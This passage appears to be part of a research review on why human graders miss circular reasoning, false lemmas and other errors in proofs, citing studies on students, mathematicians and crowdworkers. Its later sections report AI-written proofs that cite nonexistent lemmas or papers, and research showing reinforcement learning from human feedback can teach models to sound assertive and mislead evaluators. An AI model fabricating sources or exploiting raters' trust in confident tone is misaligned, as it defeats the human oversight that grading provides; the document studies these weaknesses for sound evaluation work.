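Textbooks usually avoid the circularity with a geometric proof. In a circle of radius 1, a slice with angle x has area x/2. It contains a triangle of area (sin x)/2 and fits inside a triangle of area (tan x)/2. Comparing the areas gives cos x < sin x / x < 1 for small positive x, and the same holds for small negative x. Since cos x tends to 1 as x tends to 0, sin x / x does too. Even this proof assumes the formula for the area of the slice, which a strict reader could ask to see proved.

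Whether the four-line solution is circular depends on the course and the exercise. Some courses define sin x as the infinite sum x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − ..., which students can differentiate term by term without knowing the limit. An exercise may also allow students to use any standard derivative, in which case line 3 needs no further justification.

### How step labels can pass a circular solution

If graders only have to say whether each step follows from earlier steps and known facts, even a grader with perfect judgment would pass all four lines, so the fault is in the labeling rule. To catch the circular argument, the rule would also have to forbid any step that relies on the claim itself, and graders would need a list of results that the solution may use. They would then give line 3 the negative label if the derivative was not on the list.

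*Students' understanding of the structure of deductive proof* (Miyazaki, Fujita and Jones, 2016) describes a student who seems to have judged a proof in this piecemeal way. Her class of 14-year-olds in Japan had to prove that two angles, B and D, were equal. She took their equality as one of three premises, used the premises to show that two triangles were congruent (the same shape and size), and concluded that B and D were equal. Each step is valid. A classmate objected that there was no point in using the equality if they had already said it was true, but she replied that it was a premise of her proof and she thought this was fine.

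The student had already written three correct proofs for the same problem, so she knew how to solve it. Miyazaki and colleagues argue that students like her see that each part of a proof is true and conclude that the whole proof must be true. One student's reasoning can't show how common this is, but a grading form that covers only individual steps would encourage graders to reason the same way.

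### How often school pupils notice

Kunimune, Fujita and Jones (2010), in *Strengthening Students' Understanding of 'Proof' in Geometry in Lower Secondary School*, tested a similar circular argument on 418 Japanese pupils in Grades 8 and 9. The argument was supposed to show that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, then so are angles B and C. A line AD cuts angle A in half and splits the triangle into two smaller ones. These are claimed to be congruent because AB = AC, the two halves of angle A are equal, and angle B equals angle C. The equality of angles B and C is then deduced from this congruence.

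The pupils had to say whether they accepted the argument and, if not, why. They also judged three arguments that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

| Argument | Right response | Grade 8 | Grade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the angles of one triangle | Reject | 32% | 58% |
| Tears off the corners of one triangle and fits them together | Reject | 21% | 38% |
| Sound proof using parallel lines | Accept | 74% | 80% |
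| Circular argument about angles B and C | Reject | 34% | 49% |

About two-thirds of the Grade 8 pupils and half of the Grade 9 pupils failed to see what was wrong with the circular argument. Only 15% of the Grade 8 pupils and 6% of the Grade 9 pupils rejected the sound proof, so those who rejected the circular argument were probably not rejecting proofs at random.

The two smaller triangles share the side AD, so the circular argument would be sound if it used AD = AD instead of the equality of angles B and C. A reader who remembers the correct proof may see a familiar diagram and a true conclusion and not notice that one premise is different.

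These pupils found the circular argument about as hard to reject as the argument from measurement. By contrast, only 24% of Sommerhoff and Ufer's German university students rejected the circular argument, far fewer than rejected the proof by examples. Mathematics courses may warn students less often about circularity than about proof by examples, though the two studies used different theorems in different countries.

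More years of school may not help much. Fujita and colleagues report that in *Reasoning and proof* (Heinze and Reiss, 2003), about two-thirds of the raters, who were pupils in Germany, failed to recognize circular arguments at every stage from Grade 8 to Grade 13. In the Japanese results, Grade 9 pupils did better than Grade 8 pupils, but these were different groups, and half of the Grade 9 pupils still missed the error.

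Software can catch an open assumption by checking whether the conclusion appears among the premises. Fujita and colleagues watched five learners use a program that does this. Two 14-year-olds got feedback that they could not use the conclusion to prove the conclusion, but one of them later repeated the mistake and asked why it wasn't allowed. They eventually wrote a correct proof with the interviewer's help. A similar check could help step graders with open assumptions, but it wouldn't find the circle in the sin x / x solution, because the conclusion isn't among its listed premises.

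### Circular explanations outside mathematics

People can recognize circularity in some tasks. Corriveau and Kurkul (2015) define a circular explanation as one that repeats the information in a question without adding any, and they cite earlier studies in which adults and older children preferred explanations that were not circular. According to Fujita and colleagues, this preference appears at age 5 or 6 and is well established by about 10, yet many pupils still miss circular proofs several years later. Choosing between explanations is probably easier than grading a step, because the better explanation shows what the circular one lacks, and a step grader usually sees only one solution.

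Lance Rips carried out what he believed were the first experiments on circular reasoning, which he published in 2002. He showed young adults short dialogues in which one person justified a claim to another, and asked whether the arguments were circular and whether they were reasonable. The dialogues differed in three ways:

- whether the speaker repeated an earlier claim
- whether the repetition came in the same line of justification, or in a separate part of the argument
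- whether the justification ended in something both speakers accepted

In one study, repetition and where it occurred in the argument strongly affected whether people called the argument circular. Whether the justification ended in agreed facts made very little difference. Brem (2003), in *Structure and pragmatics in informal argument*, describes the study as evidence about the roles of an argument's structure and its conversational setting.

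If graders also rely on repetition, they should notice claims that are restated or openly assumed more often than circular arguments that go through another result. The sin x / x solution doesn't repeat its claim before the last line, and whether it is circular depends entirely on what its readers already accept, which mattered least to Rips's participants. This remains a prediction, because no published experiment appears to compare detection rates for the three forms in mathematical solutions.

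Extra information can also make a circular argument harder to spot. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Some explanations also mentioned brain research irrelevant to their logic. The first group, 81 adults without training in neuroscience, rated how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to 3.

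| Average rating by non-experts | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding irrelevant neuroscience hardly changed the ratings of good explanations, but it moved circular ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. The gap between the two shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. Students taking a neuroscience course also found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not.

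Fernandez-Duque and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2015, as part of four experiments with 385 college students, and confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing, whether they are good or circular. That looks more like a general increase in leniency (a change in criterion) than a particular difficulty in spotting circularity (a loss of sensitivity).

Neither study asked people to find an error, and a low satisfaction rating is not a rejection. Still, a mathematical solution can also surround a restated claim with correct but irrelevant calculations. A grader who spends most of the time checking those calculations may be less likely to notice that they don't help prove the claim.

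### When a circular argument has some force

Hahn and Oaksford argued in 2007 that some circular arguments should make people more confident in their conclusions. They treat an argument as a reason to change the probability of a claim. Suppose someone hears a loud noise and says, "That was thunder, because there's a storm. There must be a storm, because that was thunder." The reasoning is circular, but the noise is evidence of both thunder and a storm.

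Say the chance of a storm was 30% beforehand, and such a noise has an 80% chance of occurring in a storm and a 20% chance otherwise. Hearing it then raises the chance of a storm to about 63%. Near an airport, where a similar noise might have a 60% chance of occurring without a storm, hearing it raises the chance of a storm to only about 36%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well other explanations fit the noise. If nobody had heard anything, the same two sentences would support neither claim.

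Philosophers discuss a related case in which people rely on a source of belief to defend it, such as using memory to show that memory is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports William Alston's argument that trust in basic sources like perception and memory cannot be justified any other way, and notes that many accounts of knowledge allow circular arguments of this kind.

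These defenses don't make a circular proof acceptable. Rips (2009) points out that valid deductions usually can't settle questions such as which scientific theory to accept, so people have to use less compelling reasoning, but a proof has to meet a higher standard. For example, sin 0.1 / 0.1 is about 0.998, which makes two statements more believable: that the limit of sin x / x as x approaches 0 is 1, and that the derivative of sin x is cos x. It doesn't prove either statement, and deriving each from the other adds nothing. A grader who finds that a circular solution "fits together" may be responding to real evidence that its conclusion is true, but should still reject the solution as a proof.

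### Circular reasoning in AI-written proofs

Circular reasoning seems to be fairly rare in proofs by language models. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* had ten models from 2024 and 2025 each try to prove 200 statements from school and university mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and could assign several kinds of error to the same proof. On average, it found circular reasoning in 5% of each model's failed proofs, with a range from 3% to 8%. It found a faulty deduction, which the paper calls a "logic violation", in 44% of failed proofs. When GPT-5 was the judge, the average for circular reasoning was 3%.

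Because circular arguments are much rarer than faulty deductions, graders could miss a larger share of them and still miss fewer in total. Suppose 100 failed proofs include 5 circular arguments and 44 faulty deductions. A grader who missed 76% of the circular arguments, as the German university students did, would miss about four of them. A grader who missed 10% of the faulty deductions would also miss about four.

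The 5% figure depends on the judge's labels, which the pass-or-fail human check does little to verify. Six of the paper's authors, all with a background in competitive mathematics, reviewed a sample of 240 proofs. Their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (a Matthews correlation of 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but the judge could correctly fail a proof and still give it the wrong label. The authors also found that the judge tended to be too strict.

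Both of the paper's examples of circular reasoning are debatable. One is a proof that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, based on the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The judge objected that this fact is often itself a theorem, or a consequence of the claim. As with sin x / x, the verdict depends on what the proof may assume, and the problem as printed in the paper doesn't list the allowed assumptions.

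The other example concerns a sequence that starts at 1 and changes by a fixed amount, d, at each step. The proof has to show that a certain second sequence exists whenever d is a rational number. Its claim that d must be positive comes from an earlier part that assumed the second sequence exists, so the argument is circular as written. However, the problem also specifies that 1 is the smallest number in either sequence, so d can't be negative, and the proof could have used that fact instead. Graders might therefore disagree about whether the step is circular or a true statement with the wrong justification.

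Hahn (2011), in *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, asks a similar question about psychology. She reviews examples of research practices that critics had called circular to determine whether circularity is really the underlying problem.

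## False intermediate lemmas

An argument that relies on a false lemma, or intermediate claim, fails even if every later step follows correctly from it. Suppose a solution claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and concludes that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime. The conclusion follows from the claim, but both are false because 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

A false lemma, unlike an invalid inference, is a fault in a single statement, so the grader has to check whether that statement is true. Checking that later lines use the lemma correctly doesn't reveal the error.

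AI models make this mistake in research mathematics too. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think ten questions from their own unpublished research, and each question's author commented on the answers. Martin Hairer asked about a probability measure from quantum field theory. In some answers, the model started from the false claim that this measure and a simpler one give probability zero to exactly the same events, then correctly deduced a false answer from it. The claim is true in two dimensions but not in three, the case Hairer asked about.

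How a grader can check a lemma depends on what the solution offers in support of it:

- **A faulty proof.** The proof contains an error of some other kind, such as a sign error or an invalid inference. A grader can find that error without knowing whether the lemma is true, and the negative label goes on the step where it occurs.
- **No proof.** The solution may call the lemma "well known" or say that it follows "by standard arguments". The grader has only the statement itself to judge.
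- **A citation.** The theorem may be real but misquoted, or it may need conditions that don't hold here. It may also not exist. Andrew Blumberg reported that several answers to his *First Proof* question cited nonexistent lemmas from a real paper, and that one made up an entire paper.

A lemma without a proof or a proper source can still be true. The solution then has a gap, and a grader who can't tell a gap from a falsehood may reject a true theorem.

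### A false lemma about prime numbers

The most useful experiment on false lemmas is Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). They asked 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University to judge six purported proofs on a screen. Participants could read each proof for as long as they wanted, then chose "valid" or "invalid" and rated their confidence.

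The first four proofs, about multiples of 3, were the ones Selden and Selden had used. The researchers said that students had written these four and that the last two had been submitted to a popular mathematics journal.

The sixth proof is the one with a false lemma. It concerns primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and its theorem, that there are infinitely many of them, is true. In slightly different words, the proof runs:

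1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Then we can list them as p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ.
3. Let a = p₁p₂...pₙ + 4.
4. The number a leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
5. Any number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1.
6. Each listed prime divides the product p₁p₂...pₙ but does not divide 4.
7. So none of the listed primes divides a.
8. So a has remainder 1, but none of its prime factors does.
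9. This is a contradiction.

Line 5 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The other steps are sound, so the proof would work if line 5 were true. If 5 were the only prime that leaves remainder 1, a would be 5 + 4 = 9, and there would be no contradiction. If 5 and 13 were the only ones, a would be 69, or 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3.

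Line 5 also resembles a true statement. A number with remainder 3 always has a prime factor with remainder 3, because a product of primes with remainder 1 also has remainder 1. A reader who half remembers this fact might accept line 5 without testing it.

| Purported proof | Mathematicians who rejected it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Treats odd and even n² separately, but establishes neither case | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
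| Sound, according to Selden and Selden | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n" | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| Proves the converse | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Finds the integral of 1/x by taking a limit | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Uses the false lemma about primes | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |

All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof with the false lemma, but about 44% of the students missed the error (95% confidence interval about 22% to 69%). The students missed the other two clear errors slightly more often, by one student and three students. The mathematicians' perfect score is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%.

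Fewer than 55% of students may have noticed the false lemma, because some may have rejected the proof for an unsound reason, as students did in Alcock and Weber's experiment.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs, and Inglis and Alcock don't score anyone's answers to those. Some objections were about style, but others were mathematical. One mathematician suspected the proof about the integral would work but couldn't tell how it defined the exponential function and the logarithm. The mathematicians may have disagreed because some overlooked a problem or because they had different standards for what a proof can leave unsaid, and the study can't show which.

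The study gives no false alarm rate because it has no proof that is agreed to be sound. If the proof that Selden and Selden considered sound counted as correct, the students' sensitivity (d') for the false lemma would be only about 0.4. But the mathematicians would then have a false alarm rate of 42%, which is a good reason not to score graders against that proof.

### What the eye movements show

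The two groups read the proofs in different ways.

| Measure | Mathematicians | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at formulae, all six proofs | 45% | 55% |
| Eye movements from one line to another, per proof | 78.8 | 53.3 |
| Share of reading time that passed before the first look at the last line | 50% | 66% |
| Extra look-backs where a line needed a warrant, false-lemma proof only | 14.9 | 5.0 |

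Both groups spent about the same total time on formulae, 349 seconds for the mathematicians and 370 for the students. The percentages differ because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which usually contain the logic. The false lemma about primes is written almost entirely in words, so a reader who concentrates on formulae could easily give it too little attention. However, the percentages cover all six proofs together, so they don't show how long anyone spent on line 5.

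The mathematicians' additional movements were mostly between neighboring lines. To find out whether the mathematicians were looking for warrants, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader of the false-lemma proof looked back from a line to the one before it and then returned. They classified six of the eight transitions between neighboring lines as needing a warrant. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these look-backs at transitions that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, and the students made 5.0 more.

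This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the counts appear to be totals. Someone who looked back three times at every transition would make 18 look-backs where a warrant was needed and 6 where it wasn't, a difference of 12, without searching for warrants in particular. The mathematicians' figure may therefore be larger partly because they looked back more often everywhere. The difference between the groups was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

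An eye tracker can't show why someone looked at a line or whether they understood it. Inglis and Alcock also compare whole groups, rather than comparing students who accepted the false lemma with those who rejected the proof, so their results don't show that looking back helps people catch errors. Looking back may help less with a false lemma than with an invalid inference. Rereading line 4 doesn't reveal that line 5 is false. The reader has to think of a counterexample such as 9, and the eye tracker would record at most a pause.

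Eye movements are good for testing what people say about their own reading. Some of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said that they read through a proof for its overall structure before checking the details. In this experiment, the mathematicians took half their reading time to reach the last line, and they would probably have reached it sooner if they had skimmed the proof first. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements didn't match her description. These were short proofs, though, and people may read longer ones differently.

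Inglis and Alcock suggest teaching readers to look for warrants and judge them. They point to a similar short training package, which raised scores on a reading comprehension test by 30%. They didn't test whether such training helps people find errors in proofs.

### Checks that expose a false lemma

The easiest check is to try small examples. The lemma about primes holds for 5 but fails for 9, so a grader who works upwards refutes it at the second number. A grader who picks numbers at random may miss the error, because 15 of the 24 numbers from 5 to 97 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 do have a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. A single random choice would miss the error 62.5% of the time, and three different choices about 22% of the time.

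Some false lemmas hold for many test values. A grader checking the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime could try all 40 values from n = 0 to 39 and find nothing wrong. Testing n = 41 is more effective, because all three terms are then multiples of 41 and their sum can't be prime.

Specialists use the same approach on harder material. Two AI answers to Shmuel Weinberger's question in *First Proof* relied on the same false lemma about fixed points (points that a map leaves in place). Weinberger refuted it with one of the simplest possible maps, which shifts every point on a line by the same distance.

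Paul Nelson asked ChatGPT a question about matrices of size n and saw, by setting n = 1, that its strategy couldn't work. He then looked for the first statement in the answer that isn't true in general, and found a supposedly standard existence result with a condition that never holds. A step grader could do the same, using a simple case to establish that something must be wrong before searching for the line responsible.

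Another check is to scale everything up or down. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round of the project, in which this check exposed two false inequalities. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. In one solution, the inequalities compared quantities that depend on the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes. A referee noticed that multiplying all the lengths by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Each inequality must therefore fail for boxes that are big enough or small enough, depending on which side is supposed to be larger.

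A grader can also ask what else the lemma would prove. One of the 39 solutions quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, which made the rest of the proof trivial. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but all three referees noticed that the paper contained no such theorem. Another solution relied on a lemma that, slightly weakened, would give a form of an open conjecture. A grader may not be able to tell whether such a lemma is false, but can still mark it as unjustified.

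Looking up a source can take much longer, because the grader has to find the cited work, locate the theorem, and compare its exact conditions and conclusion with those in the solution. Referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. Some of these were only misattributions that didn't affect the mathematics, but a grader can't know that before checking.

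A small difference in wording can undermine a proof. The most important step of one solution relied on a property holding everywhere, but the cited result guarantees it only almost everywhere, so it can fail on a set of measure zero. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. Paid graders working outside their specialty would probably miss such errors more often than these referees did.

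Finding the sources cited for a lemma may not settle whether it is false. One solution presented a claim about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, as a known fact and cited two sources. One proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. After spending a lot of time on the claim, the referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Few grading projects could spend that much time on every cited result. It would be less work to require solutions to state each theorem in full and say exactly where it appears, though somebody would still have to check the source.

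### AI proofs that were accepted and later found wrong

Specialists caught most of the documented false lemmas in AI proofs. Cases in which specialists initially accepted a proof with a false lemma are harder to find, and the few public ones are weak evidence of how often this happens.

The clearest reversal came in the first round of *First Proof*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten problems and released the proof attempts on February 14. OpenAI initially believed its answer to the second problem, Nelson's, was likely correct. By February 20, after reading the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, it believed the answer was wrong.

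OpenAI doesn't explain the error, so we can't tell whether it was a false lemma. Nelson's published comments are about ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's answer, not the internal model's. It is also unclear whether a specialist in Nelson's field had checked the proof before OpenAI called it likely correct. OpenAI described the project as a fast sprint, and for some problems people selected the best of several attempts. Selecting attempts that look right can favor those with well-hidden errors.

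A later case shows how an error in one paper can become a false lemma in others. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A grader who read only one of the two dependent manuscripts could have checked every calculation in it without finding the wrong sign.

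There is no sign that any specialists had accepted the three manuscripts, so this isn't a case of specialists changing their minds. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that about half of the 722 were unverified at release. He also reports that a checking program developed by his own group found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints on which he compared it with the company's internal model, which had missed them. Because that model is an AI, the comparison gives no human miss rate.

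Specialists' first impressions can also be right. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI solution to an open problem that one of the paper's authors had submitted. Three outside experts judged the argument likely correct, and they and the author have since substantially verified it. Successes like this may get less attention than reversals, which is another reason not to estimate a miss rate from well-known cases.

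The referee reports from the second round of *First Proof* would be a better source for such an estimate, since at least two people read each solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses them to build a test for AI checkers, with 24 errors across 16 proofs. But the test includes only solutions on which the referees agreed, which probably excludes many cases where one referee saw an error that another missed.

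The original reports are public and still include those cases. If one referee found eight errors in a set of proofs and another found four of them, the second referee's miss rate for those errors would be 50%. Researchers would have to allow for referees who stopped looking after finding a fatal error, and the estimate would leave out any false lemma that every referee accepted.

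## How fluency, length and confident tone change miss rates

A solution's wording may also affect how easily a grader catches an error. An argument in an earlier section relied on the false rule that every increasing sequence grows without limit. A solution can state that rule briefly or at length, with or without hesitation, and in plain words or symbols.

Length is the amount of text, confident tone is how sure it sounds, and fluency is how easily a reader can take it in. These features can vary separately. For example, a long text can sound hesitant. Dense notation and beliefs about who wrote the text may also influence a reader. The table shows how an experimenter could vary each feature while leaving the rule just as false.

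| Feature | Version of the false rule | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Take an increasing sequence. Each term is larger than the last. A sequence like this grows without limit." | Tone, difficulty of the wording, reasons given |
| Confident tone | "Clearly, an increasing sequence grows without limit" or "I think an increasing sequence grows without limit" | Length, reasons given |
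| Fluency | "Unboundedness is a property that sequences with increasing terms possess" | Meaning, length, tone |
| Dense notation | "(∀n: aₙ₊₁ > aₙ) ⇒ aₙ → ∞" | Meaning, tone, ideally also ease of reading |
| Supposed author | The same words under a professor's name or a student's | Every word |

Experiments can rarely isolate the effect of fluency, length or tone perfectly. Longer texts usually contain more claims to check, and symbols that slow a beginner down may help a mathematician. Every version also needs to include correct steps, so that researchers can distinguish a change in how readily graders flag steps from a loss of ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

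None of the experiments in this section measured step labels. Their raters judged whole answers, claims, programs or proofs.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length and tone in the same experiment. They asked 179 people, recruited online, to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Some judged answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others judged answers to trivia questions.

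Each answer came with one of nine explanations, which combined three lengths with three levels of confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about 9 words, stated only a level of confidence in the answer. Different people saw the same answer with different explanations, so answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct.

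People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

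Length therefore seems to have moved the criterion. However, the participants had almost no sensitivity to lose, since the two averages correspond to a d' of only about 0.14 and 0.25. Most participants knew little about the topics. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves and chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A grader who can check a calculation starts with much more sensitivity, and these results can't show whether a long solution would reduce it.

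One of the questions also shows why confidence in an answer is a poor substitute for a step label. Participants were asked what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. A short, confident explanation gave the right answer, velocity, but claimed that collisions conserve velocity, when they actually conserve momentum. A step grader should have marked the explanation wrong, even though a participant would have been right to trust the answer.

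Raters don't always become more lenient as texts get longer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers gave longer responses higher overall scores, up to the length at which responses became repetitive, but they reported factual errors more often in short and long responses than in medium-length ones. The responses were not matched for content, so the long ones may have contained more errors.

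### Confident tone

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, tone strongly affected how much people trusted an answer. They trusted it least when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure", and most with "I am sure".

Tone is a useful cue if the writer hesitates mainly when wrong. In this experiment, though, each answer appeared in all three tones, so tone was no guide to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues then selected only the judgments in which the tone roughly matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. A hesitant tone can therefore raise a rater's sensitivity when it reflects real uncertainty, and a uniformly confident tone removes that benefit.

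The versions differed in more than tone, because the model wrote a new explanation for each one. The long, hesitant explanation about the carts said they might move in different directions, even though they were stuck together. A reader could lose confidence because of that bad reason rather than the words "not completely sure".

Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' error labels with their own. They instructed five language models to write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 responses for several kinds of error. The three researchers carefully labeled 300 of these themselves and used their labels to estimate the true error rates, though they acknowledged that they were not strictly unbiased.

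The table gives the share of responses that each group marked as containing an error. The last column shows how much the crowd's figure changed from the hesitant to the assertive responses, relative to the change in the experts' figure.

| Kind of error | Hesitant: crowd | Hesitant: experts | Assertive: crowd | Assertive: experts | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.2% | 24.6% | −16.9 |
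| Misrepresents the request | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% | −10.7 |
| Repetition | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 10.5% | −7.4 |
| Wrong format | 9.0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −2.8 |
| Contradicts itself | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | −2.0 |
| Irrelevant content | 14.6% | 14.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% | −1.3 |

When the response was assertive, the crowd reported fewer errors of all six kinds relative to the experts. The shift was largest for factual errors, which take outside knowledge or a search to check. Hosking and colleagues found no significant effect of tone on the crowd's labels for contradictions, irrelevant content or format.

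The crowd can't have caught more errors than it reported, so dividing its figure by the experts' gives an upper limit on its detection rate. For factual errors, the limit is 57% in hesitant responses and 9% in assertive ones, so the crowd missed at least 91% of those in assertive responses if the experts' labels are right.

It's less certain that an assertive tone raised the miss rate. The crowd's overall rate of 7.1% for hesitant responses would fit a detection rate of 50% with a false alarm rate of 1%, or a detection rate of 9% with a false alarm rate of 7%. In the second case, the crowd would have missed just as many errors in hesitant responses as in assertive ones, and raised more false alarms. A result in between is more plausible, but the overall rates don't separate misses from false alarms, so they can't show whether tone changed the crowd's sensitivity or its criterion.

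The expert figures are also imprecise. They correspond to about 6 factual errors in 48 hesitant responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the apparent doubling of the true error rate could be due to chance. Length also complicates the comparison, because the hesitant responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims.

Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language, which is closer to a test of fluency. The crowd reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the experts reported them in 25.0% and 18.6%. Complex language therefore didn't make the crowd undercount factual errors more, but it may have hidden repetition, which the crowd reported in 3.2% of the complex responses and the experts in 15.2%.

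Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters could judge different kinds of error separately by pairing some responses with requests they weren't written for. This made the responses irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their more specific labels. Step graders could similarly doubt sound steps in a careless-looking solution or trust bad steps in a polished one.

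### Explanations that support a wrong answer

People who check a model's answer often see the model's own argument for it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when that argument is wrong. In the study, 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims, half of them true, were true or false. Other people had written the claims, using Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible.

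The crowdworkers were divided into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four also saw Wikipedia passages, a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides. Each single explanation included a verdict on whether the claim was true, and 78% of these verdicts were correct.

If we count ChatGPT's wrong verdicts as errors and a person's disagreement as an objection, then accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong is the detection rate, and the share of mistakes on the other claims is the false alarm rate. The last two columns show the sensitivity and criterion calculated from these rates.

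| What people saw besides the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Correct when ChatGPT was right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 61% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 79% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 87% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Explanation and passages | 43% | 87% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Explanations for both sides | 56% | 73% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing, and they accepted the wrong verdict 65% of the time. Compared with the passages, the explanation mainly made people less ready to disagree (a shift in criterion). If they had been as ready to disagree as the people who read the passages, they would have caught about 51% of the wrong verdicts instead of 35%, close to the passage group's 54%.

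These calculations are rough because they use group averages and each group had only 16 people. The groups that saw nothing or only passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so their figures only compare their own answers with it. Si and colleagues also had no group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so we can't rule out that some people followed the word "true" or "false" and paid little attention to the reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues did include answers without reasons, and adding reasons increased people's confidence, so both the verdict and the explanation probably have some effect.

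Reading the explanations took about a minute per claim and reading the passages took two and a half minutes, with almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%). Someone who measured only speed and overall accuracy would choose the explanations, even though people who read them missed more of ChatGPT's errors.

Showing people arguments for both sides made them more willing to disagree with ChatGPT, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Many chose whichever side seemed more convincing. In step grading, a second model could similarly argue that a step is wrong, but graders would then need protection from convincing objections to correct steps.

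Si and colleagues also asked people how they had reached their decisions. Among those who saw only the explanation and correctly disagreed with it, about 41% said they had noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that supported the claim. Readers can catch such a contradiction without knowing the subject, but they can't catch a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

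### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings of outputs and the language model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters approve of some wrong answers, this training can make the model better at producing them. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of a related problem. Raters gave assertive responses higher scores, and a Llama 2 model trained this way was more assertive than other models whose responses raters considered equally good.

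In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on people's ability to find errors. They collected judgments of a model's outputs before and after training, on two tasks:

- **Reading.** Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two options, and the model argued for the one it had chosen. The time limit was three minutes.
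- **Programming.** Ten students with experience in Python judged whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves, and they had ten minutes.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments of similar answers, and the other on users' general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

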